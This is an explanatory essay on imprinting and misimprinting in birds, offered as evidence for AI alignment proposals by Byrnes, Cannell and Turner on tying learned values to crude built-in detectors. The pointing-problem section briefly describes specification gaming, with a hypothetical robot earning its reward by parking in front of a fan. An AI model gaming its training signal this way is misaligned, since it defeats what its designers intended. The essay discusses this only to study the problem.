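# Filial imprinting and misimprinting as evidence on tying learned values to simple built-in detectors

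## What imprinting is, and the problem it shares with training an AI

Filial imprinting is the rapid learning by which a young animal becomes attached to a particular individual or object, normally a parent. Biologists know it best from ducks, geese and domestic chickens, whose young can walk soon after hatching and are in danger if they stray. A duckling that hatches beside its mother follows her, nestles against her, twittering softly, and becomes restless and calls shrilly when she disappears. If a duckling hatches in an incubator and first meets a moving cardboard box, it may behave the same way toward the box.

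The two ducklings learned in the same way, but one had a mother in front of it when it was ready to learn and the other had a box. *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) describes how chicks and ducklings approach almost any conspicuous object, become familiar with it, and from then on stay close to it and avoid new ones. Outside the laboratory, that object is usually the mother or a sibling, so an unselective rule gives the right result.

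Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, see imprinting as a working example of something they would like to do with AI. A simple built-in test seems to attach a lasting drive to a concept that the animal has formed on its own. Whether imprinting is a good example depends on how it works in detail and on how much a duckling has in common with an AI system.

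### The terms

Bolhuis defines filial imprinting as the process that limits a young animal's social behaviour to a particular object or class of objects. A chick has therefore imprinted if it approaches a familiar object in preference to a strange one, but not if it runs after everything, however keenly.

In sexual imprinting, an animal learns from its early companions what kind of animal to court later in life. Early writers treated this as a consequence of filial imprinting. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes the two as distinct in behaviour but interrelated. McCabe writes that sexual imprinting typically happens around the time the animal takes on its adult appearance, although experience in infancy may influence it.

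Misimprinting is imprinting on the wrong thing, such as another species, a person or an object. Observers judge the thing wrong based on what the attachment is for, but everything inside the bird may be working normally.

A sensitive period is the stretch of development in which a given experience has its strongest lasting effect. Older texts use the term "critical period", which many researchers dropped because it implies that the same experience would have no lasting effect a little earlier or later.

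A predisposition is a preference that an animal shows before it has any experience of the thing it prefers. For instance, chicks that have seen neither colour slightly prefer a red light to a yellow one. Predispositions matter here because they are evidence of what evolution built in, and much of the argument about imprinting is over how much that was.

### From Spalding's chicks to the laboratory

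People have known since antiquity that young birds follow their parents. Douglas Spalding, a British biologist, was among the first to experiment on this habit. His *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (1873, reprinted 1902) reported on more than fifty chicks. He put small hoods on some before they had opened their eyes and hatched others in a flannel bag, so that he could choose when they first saw anything. He found that chicks would follow any moving object as soon as they could walk, and that, guided by sight alone, they were no more inclined to follow a hen than a duck or a human.

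Spalding got a different result when he tested hearing. He took nine chickens from the bag and set each one nine or ten feet from a box that hid a hen. All nine headed for the box when she called, though they had never heard her call before. He concluded that chickens have an instinct to follow, and that hearing attaches them to the right object before any experience.

He also noticed that timing mattered. He kept three chickens hooded until they were nearly four days old, and when he took the hoods off, they fled from him in terror. He was sure they would have run towards him if he had unhooded them a day earlier, but he said he could not explain the change.

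In the early twentieth century, the German zoologist Oskar Heinroth studied ducks and geese closely. He also reared other birds by hand, but his owls and ravens would not breed because they courted their keepers. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz took up this work and named the phenomenon *Prägung* (imprinting) in a 1935 paper in German. In *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour*, Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen (2023) trace how much Lorenz's work owed to Heinroth and the physiologist Jakob von Uexküll, and how Lorenz nonetheless came to be known as the discoverer of imprinting.

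The English word comes from a summary that he wrote two years later. There Lorenz, in *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937), listed the points on which he thought imprinting differed from ordinary learning by association:

- It happens only in a definite period of life, which may be very short. For young partridges he put it at a few hours, ending before the chick can stand.
- Once complete, it is "totally irreversible".
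- It can fix the object of a behaviour long before the behaviour appears. A male Muscovy duck that greylag geese had hatched left them in its seventh week and lived normally among its own kind, then pursued greylags when it matured ten months later.
- It attaches the bird to a species and not to one individual, so that a parent's appearance can settle what the grown bird will court.

Lorenz's evidence that imprinting is irreversible came mostly from watching individual birds closely. In 1936 he kept a greylag gosling away from other geese for over a week, until it reliably followed people, and then gave it to a turkey hen. The gosling lived with her for two weeks and used her for warmth, but it left her to follow Lorenz whenever he walked near. After the two weeks, it began waiting outside his front door for a person to come out.

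In his 1937 summary, Lorenz did not quite claim that imprinting is instant, though that claim is usually attributed to him too. He came closest when describing greylag goslings, which look up when they first come into the light and greet whatever moves or makes a sound. After that first greeting, he wrote, only very forceful means could get the gosling to follow anything else. Most people know the blunter version in the announcement of his 1973 Nobel Prize, quoted by Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen, that a newborn duckling will follow the first moving object it sees, whether that is its mother, a cardboard box or a balloon.

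Lorenz himself distinguished more carefully between species. Curlews that had never seen any living creature but their keeper still tried only to escape from him. Greylags accepted almost anything, and there were credible reports of goslings following boats. Mallards fell in between. Lorenz had believed that they would not accept a human at all, until he quacked an imitation of the mother's call to seven ducklings while they dried under a heater. They followed him as closely as they would have followed a duck, and gave their "lost" call if he stopped quacking for long. He compared imprinting to old star maps, on which the artist had to fit the figure of a beast around a few given points. The stars stand for the bird's inborn outline of a companion, and the drawing for what it learns. Fewer stars allow more possible figures, so a bird with a sparser inborn outline can more easily accept a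 companion of the wrong kind.

Criticism of Lorenz's account grew as other disciplines took an interest in imprinting. *Back to basics* (Robledo, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of London seminars between 1959 and 1963 at which zoologists, psychologists and psychoanalysts found the critical period, the irreversibility and the species-level learning all less clear-cut than Lorenz had claimed. The ethologist Robert Hinde proposed treating a critical period as a change in the probability of learning something, which allows the period to begin and end gradually. In 1991 Bolhuis wrote that some of Lorenz's claims about how imprinting differs from other learning "cannot be maintained". He also cautioned against the word "imprinting" because it suggests an instantaneous process, whereas the young bird needs to spend some time with the object.

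By then the work had largely moved indoors. In the standard procedure, experimenters hatch chicks in darkness, show each one a conspicuous object when it is about a day old, usually for an hour or two, return it to a dark incubator, and later offer it a choice between that object and a new one. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, gives the usual measure, the preference score:

preference score = 100 × (approach towards the familiar object) ÷ (total approach towards both objects)

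A score of 50 means no preference, and a score near 100 means strong imprinting. Some objects attract chicks more than others even before training, so a careful experiment trains some chicks on one object, perhaps a rotating red box, and others on an object that is about equally attractive, perhaps a blue cylinder, then tests all of them with both. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of learning from any initial preference. The setup is quite unlike natural conditions, because neither object broods chicks as a hen does.

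### The pointing problem

The AI systems discussed here also learn. A typical one starts as a large network of adjustable numbers, set roughly at random, and training changes them bit by bit until the network does something useful. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the changes depend on a reward function, which is a fixed rule that scores the learner's situation or behaviour. Designers write the rule using things they can measure, such as points in a game or a sensor reading.

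During training, the learner forms concepts, which are patterns of internal activity that each come to represent a kind of thing. The network can use a learned concept to recognise that thing or predict what it will do. It learns these patterns from the data, and a designer cannot say beforehand which parts of the network will carry them.

Suppose an engineer wants to build a robot duckling that values being near its mother. She has to write the reward function before training starts, when nothing in the network represents "mother". She cannot reward the robot when its mother concept is active, because she does not know where in the network that concept will develop. She can instead write a test on the camera image, for example that something large and moving is in view. A real mother passes this test, but so do a dog, a person and a box on wheels. The pointing problem is the difficulty of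 making a fixed rule refer to a concept that the learner will develop later, in an unknown place and form.

A similar difficulty arose in the evolution of real ducklings. Genes cannot encode what a particular mother duck looks like from behind, at dusk, or half hidden by reeds. They can build a brain that learns this, but the duckling's drive to stay close also has to end up connected to what it learns.

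Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes the problem for brains in general. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a mostly hardwired part that holds the innate drives, and asks how the two could connect. He argues that the genome cannot wire the right neurons to the right drive, because which neurons are right depends on what the animal has learned. A learning process could work out the connection during life, but it would need a signal that indicates when the connection is right, and the source of that signal would still need explaining.

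An essay in the magazine Asterisk about his work gives a human example. A scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires and feels ashamed. The shame draws on old, mostly fixed circuitry, but nothing in that circuitry represents "colleague" or "scientist". Somehow, concepts our ancestors never had can trigger this inherited reaction.

Three terms describe the kind of solution that imprinting suggests. The seed detector is a simple built-in test, fixed before learning, whose output marks examples for the learner. In a duckling, it might respond to anything fairly large that moves and calls. The target concept is the category in the learner's model of the world that the value needs to attach to, in this case "mother". Binding is the step that ties the drive to a learned concept because that concept was active when the seed detector fired. After binding, the duckling should be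 able to pick out its mother from other ducks that would pass the original test equally well.

A seed detector serves a different purpose from an ordinary reward function, even if the two contain the same test. If the engineer simply rewards her robot whenever something large and moving is in view, the robot can earn the reward by parking itself in front of an electric fan. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the training signal in ways the designer did not want. A seed detector is meant to pick out examples only for a while, after which the value is meant to depend on the learned concept instead.

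In the duckling with the box, the detector fired and the binding step worked, but the detector fired at the box. Imprinting can also fail in a less obvious way, even when the detector fires at the mother. When a duckling looks at her, several concepts may be active or about to form, such as this duck, ducks in general, big brown moving things, and the corner of the pond where she sits. The detector's output is the same for all of them, so the drive could become tied to the wrong one. Lorenz claimed that imprinting attaches a bird to its species and not to an individual, which was in effect a claim about which of these concepts the drive ends up tied to. He made it decades before anyone posed the question for machines.

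John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a related problem that concerns human values more directly. An AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that the pictures hardly show. He ranks this world equal to one without a genocide, although he would much prefer the second. He cares about the state of the world, which he knows only through his own model of it, and a rule that scores the pictures misses this. Wentworth's problem starts with concepts in a human's head, while the duckling's drive has to be tied to a concept in the duckling's own head, but in both cases the value concerns something beyond the observations themselves.

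Byrnes uses filial imprinting as a practice exercise. He considers his sketch of it plausible but says he has not read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct. That literature is large and was not written to answer his question.

### Where evidence can come from

Laboratory experiments on chicks give the tightest control, because experimenters can decide everything a chick sees from hatching. They can therefore separate what was there before learning from what learning added, and test whether a second object displaces the first. Most such experiments last a few days and use artificial objects, so they provide less evidence about how an attachment holds up over a lifetime.

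Cross-fostering, in which parents of one species raise the young of another, is the better source for that. It shows how the animals a bird grows up with affect its courtship months or years later, and it provides evidence on whether birds learn an individual, a species or a handful of features. Conservation programmes that rear birds by hand have accidentally caused misimprinting. Cuckoos and other brood parasites lay their eggs in other birds' nests, which puts their young at risk of it in every generation. Observations of these birds give some idea of how often imprinting goes wrong outside the laboratory and what harm results, but they rarely include a proper comparison group.

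If a simulated chick with a crude detector and a learning rule behaves like a real one, the simulation shows that this mechanism is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but real chicks might still use a different one. Experiments on trained AI systems come closest to the engineer's problem, because researchers can choose the crude signal and then check what the system learned from it. How far these experiments and the evidence from birds support each other is disputed.

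## Two proposals for how a crude detector could select a learned concept

Evidence from birds can only test a mechanism that someone has specified. In 2022 two writers on AI safety, Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, each specified one for imprinting. Both think that a simple inborn detector picks out roughly the right thing early in life and helps connect an inborn drive to something the animal has learned. They differ on how the connection forms and what happens to it afterwards.

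The general idea is older. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that brains use "bootstrap cost functions", crude built-in training signals that reduce the amount of data a learner needs for a particular task. In Shimon Ullman's computer model, for example, a simple motion detector helps a program learn to recognise hands. The 2016 paper was about how a brain learns to recognise such things so quickly, whereas Cannell and Byrnes assume that it will learn to recognise them and ask how a drive comes to depend on what it has learned.

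### Cannell's correlation-guided proxy matching

Cannell (2022) set out his version in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, an essay about building AI systems that care about others. He expects an AI that grows up among other agents to learn what they want, because it has to predict them. The hard part is getting the AI to act on that knowledge, which requires connecting the part that evaluates its plans to the neurons that represent other agents' wishes. This is the pointing problem again. Cannell argues that evolution had to solve it as soon as animals had general-purpose learning systems.

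He thinks evolution's solution was probably what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. He divides the brain into an old, mostly hardwired part and a newer part that learns. In a chick, the process would go like this:

1. The old part contains an innate circuit that responds to something like a large moving thing that stays nearby. In nature this is almost always a parent.
2. The new part starts out essentially random. It learns from the chick's experience without any labels, and its circuits gradually become more complex.
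3. At some early stage, one of the learned circuits starts to fire at about the same times as the innate circuit, because the mother sets off both.
4. This correlation allows the two circuits to find each other and connect, which is the binding step.
5. The learned circuit keeps improving until it can tell the mother from other hens. The chick's following now depends on the learned circuit, which has supplanted the innate one.

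The innate circuit can be a very poor detector, because it only has to single out the right learned circuit from all the others. Cannell's example is the face detector that human babies are born with, which he describes as little more than a detector of smiley faces. Real faces still trigger it more reliably than other things a baby sees, and he thinks that is enough to locate the circuit that will later recognise faces well. Byrnes gives similar examples in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). He writes that there is some evidence that the human face detector responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and that a circuit in mice that detects approaching birds responds to an expanding dark blob in the upper part of the field of view.

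Cannell counts misimprinting as evidence for his account. He argues that if a chick's early surroundings differ too much from those of its ancestors, the innate circuit connects to the wrong learned circuit, and the chick follows a person or a glider. This is only weak support, because almost any theory that combines a crude inborn preference with fast learning predicts the same mistake. He also points out that the human brain still has an old visual system, although people rely on the cortex to see. He thinks the old system remains because the brain needs it for matching.

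For AI, Cannell suggests a shortcut that evolution never had. Researchers could train a first agent in a simulated world, search its network for the circuit that represents what other agents want, shrink that circuit, and build it into the next agent as its innate detector. This detector would be much better than anything a chick hatches with, but the method would work only if researchers could find the right circuit.

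### Byrnes's sketch of imprinting

In Byrnes's sketch, no circuit has to search for another. His model of the brain includes a set of predictors that learn during life, each with an output that runs to a fixed place in the hardwired part. For imprinting he adds a "mommy" predictor that takes mainly visual input. Byrnes describes how it would work in a gosling:

1. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the optic tectum, a region of the brainstem that does simple image processing, responds whenever something roughly mother-like is in view.
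2. Each time, it sends the predictor a training signal. The predictor adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is seeing at that moment will produce a high score in future.
3. After 16 hours the training signal stops for good, and the predictor stays as it is.
4. From then on, the hardwired part uses the predictor's score to reward the gosling for being near the imprinted object and looking at it, and also for planning to get near it.

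This arrangement largely avoids the pointing problem. The genes connect the predictor's output to the drive from the start, and experience determines what the predictor responds to, so the genes do not need to specify where a concept of the mother will form.

Byrnes told commenters that he knew very little about goose behaviour and that "this is all casual speculation". He therefore assumed the sketch's window of 13 to 16 hours rather than testing it. One commenter remembered hearing in a neuroscience class about studies, beginning with Eckhard Hess's, in which goslings that ran more towards an object imprinted on it more strongly. The sketch would not produce this effect, because a gosling that only looked at the object would get the same training signal as one that chased it.

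Another commenter objected that three hours is too short for a gosling to learn everything useful about its mother, such as how she sounds and smells. The rest of its brain also keeps learning, so the visual patterns that reach the predictor may change, and a predictor that has stopped updating would slowly become less accurate. Byrnes was not sure this would happen in a real brain. If it did, he thought it would be hard to fix directly, because after the window the gosling has no independent signal of who its mother is. The predictor could train on its own confident guesses, for example by treating anything it was 95% sure of as certain. This might keep it responding to the real mother, or gradually teach it to respond to noise. Alternatively, the mechanism might stop working, and the adolescent goose might rely on some other drive, such as a desire to be with familiar geese. Byrnes has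 since written more about when a learned value should stop updating.

Byrnes and Cannell compared their ideas in the comments on another of Byrnes's posts, *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, while discussing how rewards can depend on learned knowledge. Byrnes gave the example of a student who opens a report card and finds only top grades. This is rewarding, but the student's brainstem cannot read, so the reward must depend on what the cortex has learned. Byrnes then restated proxy matching in his own terms. In his version, the brainstem checks whether the scene passes a crude test and sends the result to the amygdala, where a learning system with much richer visual information uses it as a label. The crude signal and the learning system's output then both go to the circuits that trigger innate reactions.

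He listed two further features as optional. The learning could stop after a critical period, and the crude signal could lose influence with age while the learned signal gained it. Cannell thought the shift in influence was required. A young animal must be relying on the crude signal, since otherwise it could not imprint on the wrong thing, but an adult does better to rely entirely on the learned signal.

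The proposals still differ on whether a chick can keep getting better at recognising its mother. In Cannell's account, the connection is settled early but the learned circuit it leads to keeps improving, so recognition could improve for weeks. In Byrnes's imprinting sketch, the predictor itself stops learning, so the chick would have to rely on what it had learned in three hours.

Byrnes calls proxy matching "very much on the right track", but he does not expect it to give an AI exactly the goal its designer intended. So he would judge a training plan by whether the goal it is likely to produce is acceptable, not by how good the intended goal sounds.

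### Can the genome reach a learned concept at all?

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, published the same year, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) makes an argument that seems to rule out much of what Cannell proposes. Designers who want an AI to value trees face the pointing problem, and Turner argues that the genome has the same difficulty with the human brain. If the cortex starts out random, the concept of death will not form in a predictable place, so no gene can build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and makes him afraid. The same goes for thoughts about family, cheating on a partner, or seeking power.

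Turner considers whether a hardwired circuit could get around this by using a concept's usual location in the brain, if everyone's concepts develop in roughly the same arrangement. He objects that people who are blind from birth have very differently organised brains. A circuit that checked for the concept of a person where sighted people have it would miss theirs, and they would lack whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. He thinks it more likely that no such circuit exists.

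The genome can use the senses because the nerve cells of the eye are in predictable places. Turner has no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces that is wired to the retina and triggers a reward. He concludes that such simple circuits, together with general learning, produce most human values indirectly. In August 2022 he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 3%. He raised this to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a training method that can confine some of what a network learns to a chosen region. He said it was not clear that genes do anything similar.

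Cannell replied in the comments that evolution had solved this problem "over and over" by proxy matching. Turner answered that he could not see how this showed that the genome reliably locates learned concepts. Cannell said proxy matching was a hypothesis about how the genome does so, and that he expected it to be reliable only when an animal's early surroundings are fairly normal. Turner told another commenter that imprinting was not a real example, because it relies on things the senses detect directly. He asked what simple test could pick out the concept of being cheated.

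Cannell does not claim that the genome contains an address for "mother", and Turner does not deny that a crude detector can influence what an animal comes to value. They disagree about how far that influence can go. A simple test can find a mother duck because she is large, moves and calls, but being cheated has no characteristic look or sound. Cannell's most ambitious answer to this kind of case concerns jealousy, which he thinks takes two steps. Attraction first binds to a particular person and holds attention on them. Crude detectors for gaze, smiling and laughter then help to locate the concept that this person is attracted to someone else. The first binding would thus help to set up a more abstract one. He offers this proposal, which duckling behaviour could not test, in a footnote. His only support there is that it would explain why people are less prone to jealousy over inanimate objects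 than to anger at them.

Another commenter suggested that the genome could encode the equivalent of ten pictures of trees, and that the developed brain could then search for the neuron that responds to them most strongly. A third suggested a face detector that stores whichever face a baby sees most. Turner agreed that genes could build such a face detector, but he doubted that it would locate the concept of family, because it would pick out adoptive parents as readily as biological ones, much as a gosling may imprint on its keeper. A later reviewer argued that Turner had overlooked the old circuits that regulate the body. On this view, the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting bodily signals such as fear, which automatically ties their concepts to the old circuits. Turner thought that some of this probably happens, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

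The comment most useful for interpreting imprinting described two things a crude detector might do. It might label a concept, which then takes over control of the drive, as Cannell and Byrnes propose. Or it might trigger a reward, so that the animal learns to approach whatever the reward comes with and forms concepts along the way because they help. The second case has no binding step, and the detector continues to determine what is rewarding. A chick's attachment to its box should then fade if the box stops triggering the detector, and a new object that triggers it more strongly should be able to draw the chick away.

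### Can a poor detector train a good one?

In his exchange with Byrnes, Cannell also suspected that a crude detector's labels alone would not be enough to train a highly accurate one. In his example, a crude cat detector labels a collection of images, a fifth of which show cats, and makes many mistakes. He thought the learner should also use its general knowledge of what the images in its experience look like, and accept a new image only if it resembles the labelled cats and is close to something the learner has seen. The learner could then reject a stuffed animal that would fool the crude detector, even if it had never seen one in training.

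This helps with things that were absent during training, but not with a dog that was present throughout and regularly set off the cat detector. The following example uses invented numbers to show the difficulty.

A duckling experiences 1,000 moments. Its mother is in view for 600 of them, another moving thing for 50, and neither for 350. Its detector fires on 90% of the moments with the mother, 70% of those with another moving thing, and none of the rest. The duckling's brain has two candidate concepts, "mother" and "moving thing", and each is active exactly when the thing it represents is in view. A concept agrees with the detector when both are active or both are inactive.

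| In view | Moments | Detector fires | "Mother" agrees | "Moving thing" agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 600 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Another moving thing | 50 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Neither | 350 | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 575 | 905 | 925 |

If the drive binds to the concept that agrees with the detector most often, it binds to "moving thing". It also binds to "moving thing" if it selects the concept most correlated with the detector, because the correlation is about 0.85 for "moving thing" and 0.81 for "mother".

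The reason is quite general. Take any class of *n* moments, and suppose that the detector fires on a fraction *p* of them. A concept that leaves the class out agrees with the detector on the moments when it stays silent, which is *n*(1 − *p*). A concept that includes the class agrees when the detector fires, which is *np*. Adding the class to the concept therefore changes the agreement by

*np* − *n*(1 − *p*) = *n*(2*p* − 1)

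This is positive whenever *p* is more than one half. In the example it is 50 × (1.4 − 1) = 20, which is the gap between 905 and 925. (With correlation the cut-off depends on how common everything is. Here it would be a little under one half.)

So the concept that agrees best with a detector consists of every class on which the detector fires more than half the time. This partly answers the question about cats. A poor detector can train a better one if its mistakes are scattered. The duckling's detector misses the mother 60 times, but the learned concept includes those moments because the detector usually fires when she is in view. If the mistakes are systematic, the learner learns them too. A cat detector that fires on most small dogs will train a detector of cats and small dogs.

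More data of the same kind does not help. With 10,000 moments, the gap grows from 20 to 200, and the learner has even more reason to choose "moving thing".

A prior preference among concepts could change the outcome. Suppose the duckling's brain favors binding to particular individuals, which acts as a 30-point penalty on a broad concept such as "moving thing". After 1,000 moments, the scores are then 905 for "mother" and 895 for "moving thing", so the drive binds to the mother. But the gap in agreement grows by 20 points every 1,000 moments while the penalty stays fixed, so the two concepts tie at 1,500 moments and "moving thing" leads after that.

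A short window protects a preference like this because the window ends before the data can outweigh the preference. It may also end before any rival, meaning another moving thing, appears. If each moment independently has a 5% chance of containing a rival, a window of 10 moments has a 60% chance of containing none, while a window of 100 moments has less than a 1% chance. Real encounters come in clusters, since a dog that appears will probably stay for a while. A real window would therefore tend to contain either no rivals or many moments with one.

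Surroundings without rivals have a similar effect. Without the 50 moments that contain another moving thing, "mother" and "moving thing" each match the detector on 890 of the remaining 950. Even a slight preference for one concept then decides between them, and more data will not overturn it unless a rival appears. Some preference is still necessary, because the tie itself does not select "mother". "This duck" and "ducks in general" also tie until a second duck comes into view, so the detector alone cannot determine whether a bird imprints on an individual or on a species.

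Evolution could also improve the detector. If the detector required a mother's call as well as movement, and therefore fired on only 20% of the moments with other moving things, "mother" would score 930 and "moving thing" 900. Spalding's chicks headed for the call of a hen they had never heard, which suggests that hearing may play this role.

Suppose an experimenter removes the mother and puts a moving box in her place for the same 600 moments. The detector fires on 70% of them, as it does for other moving things. The concept "this box" agrees with the detector on 420 + 15 + 350 = 785 moments, and "moving thing" on 420 + 35 + 350 = 805. The gap is still 20, so the 30-point preference for individuals, which would have kept the duckling from following dogs, now ties the drive to the box.

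If the mother then comes back for another 1,000 moments like those in the table, a duckling that has stopped learning stays with the box. If the duckling is still learning, "mother" scores 1,450 over the whole period, "this box" scores 1,210, and a concept that covers both scores 1,690. More experience would therefore make the duckling accept its mother without giving up the box.

### Four predictions

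The two proposals lead to four predictions that experiments on birds could test.

1. The detector is cruder than the concept. A newly hatched chick should approach many things that it will ignore or avoid once it has imprinted. If chicks could already pick out their own mother before any experience of her, there would be nothing for binding to explain.

2. Errors arise mainly in the window. A few hours with a box should have a lasting effect if they fall within the sensitive period and little effect if they come a week later. If a chick were equally easy to redirect at any age, the window would not be doing the work that both proposals give it.

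3. The learned concept replaces the detector. An imprinted chick should prefer its familiar object even to a new one that chicks without experience find more attractive. Damage to the detector should prevent imprinting if it comes before the window, but it should leave an existing attachment mostly intact. Cannell is firmly committed to this. Byrnes is less so, since he allows that the optic tectum might go on helping, for example by detecting whether the imprinted object is on the move.

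4. Updating stops. Once the window has closed, no amount of time with a new object should attach the chick to it. Both proposals imply this, but they differ on whether the chick can go on learning about the object it already has. Suppose a hen changes in appearance a little at a time after the window closes. On Cannell's account the chick could keep up with the changes, while on Byrnes's it should recognise her less and less.

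## Experiments on what newly hatched chicks prefer before any learning

To find out what evolution built into a chick, researchers have to test it before it has learned anything by sight. They hatch the chicks in darkness, as in imprinting experiments, but skip the training and keep them in the dark until the test begins, because chicks learn from almost anything they see. Bolhuis cites work from the 1960s in which chicks approached objects that resembled the surroundings they had grown up in.

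In the test, a chick stands in a running wheel or a short runway between two objects, and the experimenters measure how far it runs towards each or how long it stays nearby. They usually test each chick only once, because the test itself gives the chick visual experience. McCabe notes that chicks can imprint on a striking object in 15 minutes, so they may learn even during a short test. Such learning could amplify a slight initial preference but should not create one, since both objects are in view.

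Rearing chicks in the dark excludes only visual experience. The chicks can still hear, move and feel a hand picking them up, and these experiences turned out to matter.

### The stuffed jungle fowl

Studies of brain damage revealed the best-known predisposition. The neuroscientist Gabriel Horn and his colleagues at Cambridge were studying the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a small forebrain region that chicks need to remember what they have imprinted on. Horn compared several experiments in which his group had destroyed this region. The damage eliminated learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders but, as McCabe recounts, only partly removed preferences for a stuffed jungle fowl, a bird that resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. This suggested that something besides memory was drawing the chicks to the fowl.

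Mark Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn followed this up in 1985 with day-old chicks. One group saw a rotating stuffed fowl, another saw a rotating red box, and a third saw only white light. The chicks then chose between the fowl and the box either 2 or 24 hours later. All three groups, including the chicks trained on the box, preferred the fowl more strongly at 24 hours than at 2. Training also affected their preferences, by about the same amount at both times. The effects of learning and of a growing preference for the fowl therefore seemed to add together.

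In a companion experiment, chicks spent two one-hour periods in running wheels in the dark when they were about 24 hours old. Two hours later they had no preference between the fowl and the box. At about 50 hours old they preferred the fowl, although they had never seen anything before the test. Chicks left undisturbed in the incubator did not develop this preference. Later work found that time in the wheel had this effect only between roughly 20 and 40 hours after hatching. Other stimulation also works, and more recent experiments use several sessions of rhythmic music.

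Running in a wheel or hearing music teaches a chick nothing about what a hen looks like, so the stimulation must be bringing out a preference that was ready to develop. McCabe suggests that the trigger is mild stress, which an isolated chick would also feel and which would then send it towards other chickens. Bolhuis took the result as a warning against dividing behaviour neatly into the innate and the learned, since the chick needs some experience to develop the preference, though not experience of hens.

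Johnson and Horn then tested which features of the fowl the chicks were responding to. They reassembled the wings, head, rump and legs of one specimen in an unnatural arrangement. They also cut up the pelt of another and stuck the small pieces on a rotating box. The chicks preferred an intact fowl to the box covered in pieces, but not to models with recognizable parts of a fowl. They also didn't prefer a whole fowl to a head and neck mounted on a box. Johnson and Horn concluded in 1988 that the important features were in the head and neck. Later experiments, some with simple face-like patterns, narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth.

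The chicks also did not prefer the fowl to a stuffed gadwall duck, or even to a stuffed polecat, which preys on chickens. The lack of preference between fowl and polecat is weak evidence that both attract chicks for the same reason, although reviews often cite it as evidence that a polecat's head attracts chicks.

Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, tested the head's role directly by giving two-day-old chicks a choice between two stuffed mallards, one with black card over its wings and the other with it over its head. Ten of 11 chicks ran further towards the duck whose head they could see. When the choice was between two polecats, one with its head covered and the other with its trunk covered, seven chicks ran further towards each. For comparison, 10 of 12 chicks ran further towards an intact fowl than towards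 a scrambled one.

So the sight of a head attracts chicks, even when the head is a duck's. The polecat's head may attract them too, but the rest of the animal may trigger a fear response that cancels the attraction. Alternatively, a polecat's head may not look enough like a bird's, although chicks respond to photographs of human faces. With only 14 chicks, the experiment could also have missed a modest preference. Rosa-Salva and colleagues consider the question unresolved.

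### Moving dots

A stuffed hen on a turntable has the right shape but does not move like a hen. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested how chicks respond to a hen's movement without its shape. They filmed a walking hen, marked 13 points on its body, mainly at the joints, and showed only those points as bright dots on a dark screen. People who watch the dots immediately see a walking animal.

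The experiment used 765 chicks that had hatched a few hours earlier and had spent half an hour on a treadmill in the dark. Each chick spent six minutes in a runway with a different display at each end. The chicks spent more time near moving dots that depicted a walking hen than near the same dots turning as a rigid object, or near dots that moved at random.

The researchers then scrambled the hen by shifting each dot a centimetre in a random direction without changing how the dot moved. People no longer see a hen in this display, though they still see something alive. The chicks liked it as much as the unscrambled hen, and more than the rigid or random dots. They also preferred a walking cat to rigid and random movement, but showed no preference between the cat and the hen.

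This is stronger evidence than the original polecat result because chicks here preferred the predator to a neutral alternative, and each comparison used at least 95 chicks. The hen, the scrambled hen and the cat all have what Vallortigara and colleagues call semi-rigid motion, as does any walking vertebrate. In this kind of motion, dots on the same part of a limb stay a fixed distance apart while their distance from the body changes.

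Researchers have not found every preference they have looked for. An earlier study by Wood reported that chicks come to prefer slowly rotating objects, perhaps because slow movement helps them build an accurate picture of an object. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, kept chicks for five days between two screens showing the same object, which turned once every 5 seconds on one screen and once every 1.25 seconds on the other. With a blue cube, the chicks spent 55% of their time near the faster version, which could have been chance. With irregular shapes like those in Wood's study, the figure was 58%, which was statistically significant. At a lower frame rate, which matched Wood's, the chicks preferred the faster version of both kinds of object.

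Lemaire cautioned that a preference measured over days reflects learning as well as predispositions. The experiments are therefore evidence against a preference for slow objects, but they do not show an inborn preference for fast ones.

### What the detector responds to

Chicks also prefer certain colours and sizes. Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* that chicks in their first two hours of sight preferred red to yellow and blue to green, but not red to orange. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* that newly hatched chicks approach both large stimuli and red ones. The table lists what chicks without visual experience do and do not distinguish.

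| Feature | Chicks prefer | Chicks show no preference between |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An intact fowl to scrambled pelt; a duck with a visible head to one with a hidden head | A fowl and a duck; a fowl and a polecat; a whole fowl and a head on a box |
| Movement | A walking hen, a scrambled hen or a walking cat to rigid or random dots | A hen and a cat; a hen and a scrambled hen |
| Colour | Red to yellow; blue to green | Red and orange |
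| Size | Large to small | |

Chicks also favour things that start moving by themselves, change speed, or travel in line with their long axis. Johnson and Bolhuis separated general predispositions, for simple features such as colour, from specific ones, for combinations such as a head and neck. No evidence suggests that the general kind needs handling or music to bring it out. A chick therefore probably has several crude detectors, and those in the table respond to features that hens share with many other animals.

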